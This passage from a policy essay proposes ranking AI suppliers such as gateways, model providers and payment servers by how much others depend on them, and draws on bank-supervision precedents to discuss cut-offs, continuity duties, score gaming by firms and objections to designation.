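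LiteLLM's reports on ordinary faults are useful for checking the formula. In September 2026, one customer's model provider kept failing while a data store that the gateway used was unreachable. The gateway's record of its retries grew until the gateway ran out of memory, and the customer's machines shut it down dozens of times. In DebtRank, a partly failed supplier passes on part of the harm, but here repeated failures upstream brought down the whole gateway. In July, another fault doubled or tripled some teams' daily spending while every request succeeded, so it would not appear in an outage log.

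### How suppliers could lower their scores

G could leave the top of the ranking by splitting into two firms, one serving S1 and the other S2. They would score 0.36 and 0.24, behind both T and A, even if they ran the same software on the same servers. Splitting by function wouldn't work, because if one firm dealt with customers and the other did the routing behind it, each would still score 0.60.

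The regulator can detect a sham split by looking for shared owners, servers, code and keys, and for outages that start in the same minute. It should then score the two firms as one. If the split is real and each firm can keep running when the other fails, the danger has fallen and the scores should be lower. A rehearsal in which one firm shuts down for an hour would help to distinguish a real split from a sham.

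Hiding a subcontractor mostly benefits the subcontractor. If G leaves A out of its filing, G's score stays at 0.60 while A's falls to 0.20. G might do this because its contract with A requires confidentiality, or to keep customers from buying directly from A. The regulator should find the omission by comparing both companies' filings, since A's customer list ought to include G.

If A and G both conceal the link between them, their outages may still reveal it. Suppose A has 12 separate outages in a year and G has errors in 2% of all hours. If these failures were unrelated, there would be less than a one in ten million chance that six or more of A's outages would coincide with errors at G. That much overlap would be strong evidence of a connection, although the cause might be a cloud host that both use.

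Nominal fallbacks are probably the easiest way to game the ranking, because they require only a statement. If S1 declares that its staff could arrange half the repairs by hand, instead of a tenth, G's score drops from 0.60 to 0.44 and T moves into first place. S1 may believe this, or G may have supplied the wording, so a regulator should be suspicious when many customers of one supplier describe their fallback in the same words. A regulator can also check the claims against outage records. If B takes over when A fails, B's traffic from G should rise within the declared switching time. If several gateways name B as their fallback, their combined claims shouldn't exceed its spare capacity.

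Some organizations will want to push scores up instead, so checks need to look for overstatement as well as understatement. A hospital that expects designation to bring faster repairs has a reason to exaggerate its dependence, and a supplier may try to make a rival look indispensable.

### What a fair test would need

The Cloudflare and LiteLLM cases are weak evidence that dependence is a better measure than compute or reach. They are famous because so many others relied on these suppliers, so a measure of dependence will naturally do well on them. The comparison is also unfair to compute, which the AI Act uses to find dangerous capabilities, not to predict outages.

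A fair test would finalize the scores before the failures happen. It would then record every failure that lasts longer than a set time, including those at suppliers with low scores, and measure losses the same way each time, perhaps by surveying a random sample of customers. The impact score should have to predict losses better than simpler measures such as revenue, number of users and number of direct dependents, which cost less to collect.

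Checking the ranking against actual failures would take many more incidents than are available. A ranking with no value would still identify the more damaging of two failures half the time, and would get three such pairs right in a row one time in eight. If a good ranking is right 70% of the time, distinguishing it from chance by the usual statistical standards would take about 47 independent pairs, or nearly 100 failures. Showing that it is better than a user count, which presumably also beats chance, would take more.

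The prediction errors could help to show what the scores miss. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a set of observable indicators can match the full risk only if the set omits nothing relevant. If the scores explain 60% of the variation in losses, the other 40% comes from hidden links, a poor formula or chance. Repeated failures of the same supplier can help to separate these causes, because errors due to chance tend to average out, unlike those from a hidden link.

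Regulators can test individual link weights much sooner by asking users to rehearse the loss of a supplier. They would learn little from rehearsals about stolen keys or bad answers, and few firms would agree to switch off two models and a cloud host together. But regulators can use the results to correct the weights that most affect the ranking, such as how much G would lose without A.

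## Setting the cut-off and choosing the duties that follow

A ranking doesn't determine how many suppliers should carry extra duties. In the invented network, a cut-off of 0.50 would include the gateway G (0.60), the payment server T (0.51) and the model provider A (0.50). A list of the top two would exclude A, although it scores almost the same as T. The regulator also has to choose the duties, and the right cut-off depends on how much those duties cost and how much harm they prevent.

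### Scores, lists and bands

A fixed cut-off lets suppliers predict whether they will qualify, but the regulator can't predict how many will. A list of the top 20 fits a fixed budget, but a supplier can join it because a rival shrank. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses both methods to decide which banks to supervise directly, according to its *Significance Assessment* (2025). A bank qualifies if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed both €5 billion and 20% of its country's GDP. It can also qualify as one of the three most significant banks in its country, so the ECB supervises some banks even in countries where every bank is small.

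Graded bands attach heavier duties to higher scores. In the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the lowest band runs from 130 to 229 basis points and requires a bank to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The next three bands require 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, and a fifth requires 3.5%. The fifth band is empty, but it gives the largest banks a reason not to grow into it. There is still a jump at the cut-off, since a bank that scores 129 needs no extra capital.

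The Basel Committee fixed these thresholds at the end of 2012 and has not had to raise them, although the sampled banks' total exposures grew from €66 trillion in 2013 to €112 trillion in 2024. Each score is a share of the total, so market-wide growth doesn't push more banks over the thresholds. Impact scores are also shares, so their thresholds don't need the constant updating that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP does.

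The list of banks is also very stable. The FSB (2025) kept 29 banks on it and moved three between bands. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), the 2026 list has the same 29 banks, with BNP Paribas one band higher and the Japanese bank MUFG one band lower. A list of AI suppliers would probably change faster, as the ranking of Hungarian companies did.

### Where to put the line

Designation is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed its cost. For outages, the break-even point is:

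break-even score = yearly cost of the duties / (value of downstream services per day × days of outage prevented per year)

Suppose the services that depend on AI agents are worth €400 million a day. Each year, a set of duties costs each supplier and its customers €2 million and prevents half a day of outage. The break-even score is 2 / (400 × 0.5) = 0.01, so the duties pay for themselves at suppliers whose failure would cost at least 1% of downstream value. If outage reports alone cost €100,000 a year and prevent a twentieth of a day of outage, they are worthwhile from 0.5%. A regulator could therefore require only outage reports from suppliers in a lower band and apply the full set of duties in a higher one.

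All these figures are invented, and the days of outage prevented are the hardest to estimate. Financial regulators disagree about whether the chance of failure should matter. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* counts only the impact of a bank's failure. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to assess how likely a nonbank financial company is to get into serious trouble, and to designate it only if the expected benefits justify the costs.

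For AI suppliers, it seems better to base the cut-off on a common outage rate than on each supplier's own record. A young company with no outages in 18 months may just have been lucky, and its customers would suffer as much as any other supplier's in an outage. A supplier's own record can help decide how often to inspect it.

### Entering and leaving the list

A supplier near the cut-off could gain and lose its duties several times a year. With a single cut-off at 1%, quarterly scores of 0.97%, 1.02%, 0.98% and 1.03% would change its status three times. If the supplier instead gains its duties at 1% but loses them only after a full year below 0.8%, it would gain them in the second quarter and keep them.

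Under Better Regulation's *Article 47 Reasons for ending direct supervision by the ECB* (2014), a bank designated for its size, economic importance or cross-border activity must meet none of those criteria for three consecutive years before direct ECB supervision can end. The ECB stopped supervising the French mortgage refinancer C.R.H. directly under this rule from January 2022. For large online platforms, the European Commission ends a designation after one full year below 45 million users. One year suits AI suppliers better than three, since many customers can change gateways within months.

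Suppliers may also try to look smaller when the regulator measures them. Global Relay's *Basel Committee Consultative Document* reports that the Basel Committee proposed rule changes in March 2024 because some banks were doing this, a practice known as window-dressing. Averaging a supplier's score over the year would make window-dressing much harder.

If missing data mean a supplier's score could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, the regulator should ask for the missing facts and set a deadline. If the supplier withholds them, the regulator can use the higher figure. If a customer withholds them, it would be fairer to fine the customer, because using the higher figure would impose duties on the supplier for the customer's silence.

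### The hearing and the expert override

Before the regulator decides whether to designate a supplier, the supplier should see the links and weights behind its score and have time to challenge them. This is awkward when the evidence is confidential. For example, a hospital may not want its supplier to know that it has no backup. In such cases, the regulator could show the supplier only totals and let an independent examiner check the individual answers.

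The American proposal adds a useful step in which the Council, after a preliminary evaluation, would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat without designation. In the invented network, A could roughly halve its score by helping the gateway G to connect to a rival and test the switch. Few companies want to make it easy to switch to a rival, but the prospect of avoiding designation would give A a reason to do so.

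An override lets experts correct a score that is plainly wrong. The Basel Committee expects overrides to be rare and requires documented evidence that others can verify. It also asks a bank's home supervisor for a stronger justification to lower the requirement than to raise it. AI regulators would need the same rule to guard against governments that want to protect a national champion.

LiteLLM, a gateway that attackers compromised twice in 2026, has a low outage score but held many customers' keys. Any gateway that customers run themselves also holds many customers' keys, so a separate ranking for break-ins is better than having experts override LiteLLM's score.

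### Duties that fit the reason

Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

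These duties suit a model that could help someone build a weapon. They would do little for the letting agency whose repair agent has stopped. A provider could test its model thoroughly, guard it well and still retire it next month. Suppliers designated for dependence need continuity duties, which keep customers working when the service fails or changes. Four seem most useful:

| Duty | What the supplier would do | What it would miss |
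|---|---|---|
| Tested failover | Switch off part of the service once a year and show that customers' work moves to a backup in the declared time | Stolen keys and wrong answers |
| Notice | Warn customers 30 days before changing a model version and 12 months before retiring one | Urgent security fixes and government orders |
| Portability | Let customers export their settings, logs and training examples in a standard format | Differences in how a rival's model behaves |
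| Outage reports | Tell the regulator within 24 hours when an outage began, whom it affected and which supplier caused it | Errors that build up while the service keeps running |

The duties and periods in the table are proposals. Article 53 is the closest the Act comes to them. It requires providers to keep their documentation current for firms that build on a model, but it doesn't require them to warn those firms before the model changes.

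Suppliers can also end a dependency deliberately. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran by default on an Anthropic model that Windsurf had adapted. When reports emerged that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which also sells a coding agent, cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic's executives said openly that they didn't want to help their main competitor.

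Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would bar model providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers on price, speed or quality. The rule might have protected Windsurf, but it wouldn't help in an outage, when a neutral provider fails all its customers equally. Notice and portability would help in both situations, though a customer in Windsurf's position could take only its training examples to a rival and would have to use them to adapt a new model.

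### Compute and dependence side by side

Combining the two tests gives four groups, shown here with illustrative examples.

| | High dependence | Low dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **High compute** | A leading model behind thousands of firms' agents: Article 55 and continuity duties | A frontier model before its release: Article 55 duties |
| **Low compute** | An old model that letting agencies rely on, or the payment server T: continuity duties, plus security duties that match its permissions | A hobbyist's translation model: ordinary rules |

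A model can move between groups as it ages. It might start above the compute threshold with few users while its developer tests it, then gain reach as businesses adopt it. If lawmakers later raise the threshold tenfold, the model could fall below it while keeping most of its customers. Its provider would then have less reason to test for new dangers, but should have as much reason as before to give customers notice before switching it off.

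Some capable models would be in the wrong row. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. The first row should therefore also include models that a regulator designates because of their test results.

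### One track or two

A regulator that can use only one test has good reasons to choose compute. It can apply a compute test before a model is released, whereas dependence appears only after customers have adopted a service. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that compute is fairly easy to verify and that a high threshold spares small developers. A compute test is also aimed at harms that cannot be reversed, such as the spread of instructions for a weapon, whereas engineers can end an outage.

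Dependence cannot be the only test, because it misses dangerous models before their release, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. But it measures harm to others directly and keeps working when training methods change. It also catches suppliers that train no models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, so neither law could reach G or T.

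Two separate tracks cover both problems but require a second set of data, staff and decisions. Each track would have its own cut-off and duties, and a provider could be on one, both or neither. To limit the burden, a provider on both could file one incident report and undergo one security audit.

Merging the tests into a single score would take less work but be much worse. If both tests are scored from 0 to 1 and count equally, an unreleased frontier model and an indispensable payment server could each score 0.5, even though the model needs testing for dangerous abilities and the server needs a backup.

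### Designating the model or the firm

The AI Act classifies models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop them. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators can follow it more easily.

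Their main argument is that some risks don't belong to any one model. A company might fail to vet its staff, let a rival steal a secret training method, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Rules for individual models also require someone to decide when an updated model counts as new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report big decisions in between.

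Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their proposed spending test. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that the few frontier developers would find it hard to hide. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, the test will miss the firms that make them. They accept this and say they have no very good answer, though they still expect the largest developers to pose distinctive risks. They also suggest a hybrid, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the rules.

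That hybrid would suit the capability track, since the compute test would still cover a newcomer that spends little on research but has a large model. Research spending is irrelevant to dependence, because a gateway run by ten people can be indispensable. The regulator should designate the firm for a named service, as the Digital Markets Act does with platforms. Google could then have continuity duties for its gateway but not for every experimental model it hosts.

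### Models that nobody operates

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, don't fit this scheme neatly. Thousands of firms may depend on one, but its developer can't restore service or switch the model off on other people's machines. If one host fails, customers can move to another that runs the same weights, which makes an open model a good fallback for a closed one.

The large hosts should therefore have to provide failover and report outages. The developer could still publish fixed versions, warn users about flaws and keep a contact point for security reports. A small developer might stop doing even that, in which case the regulator could pay a university or a foundation to maintain a widely used model, though the new maintainer couldn't make anyone install its corrected versions.

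The Act does part of this already. Article 53 exempts many open models from its documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. Article 55's cybersecurity duty fits open models less well, because weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. The duty would be more useful if regulators applied it to the release process, so that attackers can't replace the official copy with an infected one.

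### Objections to designating for dependence

Designation might lead investors to expect the government to rescue a supplier. The Basel Committee warns that banks take more risks when investors expect state support, and that this distorts competition. A designated model provider might likewise borrow more cheaply and expand faster than is safe. Investors probably already expect support for the largest providers, but designating an obscure payment server would give them a new reason to expect it.

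Continuity duties reduce this problem, because a government can let a supplier fail if its customers can leave in time. The law could also require each designated supplier to set aside enough money to run its service for 90 days after a collapse, which would protect customers but not shareholders.

Designation could also entrench the leading companies, because cautious customers might treat it as a seal of approval and avoid other providers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures for spending on access to models through programming interfaces. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total, although OpenAI's share had fallen from half at the end of 2023. Portability works against entrenchment by making it easier for customers to switch.

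The danger is greater for small suppliers. Two people who run a popular tool server can't afford to spend €2 million a year on compliance. They might close it or sell it to a larger company, and the regulator would then have caused the failure it was trying to prevent. Lighter duties in the lowest band would help, and so would letting large customers pay for the backup.

Regulators may not have enough staff for this. The ECB directly supervises only 112 banking groups and leaves 2,139 smaller institutions to national authorities. If an AI regulator started with 20 suppliers and each took half of one person's time, it would need ten people in addition to those who collect the data. Ten people is a quarter of the AI Office's safety staff, so the dependence track would need new posts or a different agency. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that technical expertise will stay scarce even where there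 is enough money.

Ordinary outage rules may be enough. They could require hospitals and banks to keep tested backups, whoever their supplier is, and contracts could make suppliers pay for downtime. The American proposal for finance is similar. The Council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the market and would designate a company only if that failed, so it might never designate one. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the Council has designated no company in over a decade, and that the last designated companies lost that status early in the first Trump administration.

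Ordinary rules are probably enough for most AI suppliers, and they cost less. These rules fail when many customers name the same backup, which may have room for only a few of them. Finding that problem requires seeing all the plans together, and only the suppliers can add the missing capacity. A regulator could start with rules for customers, add up the backups they declare, and designate the suppliers whose customers would not have a backup with enough room.
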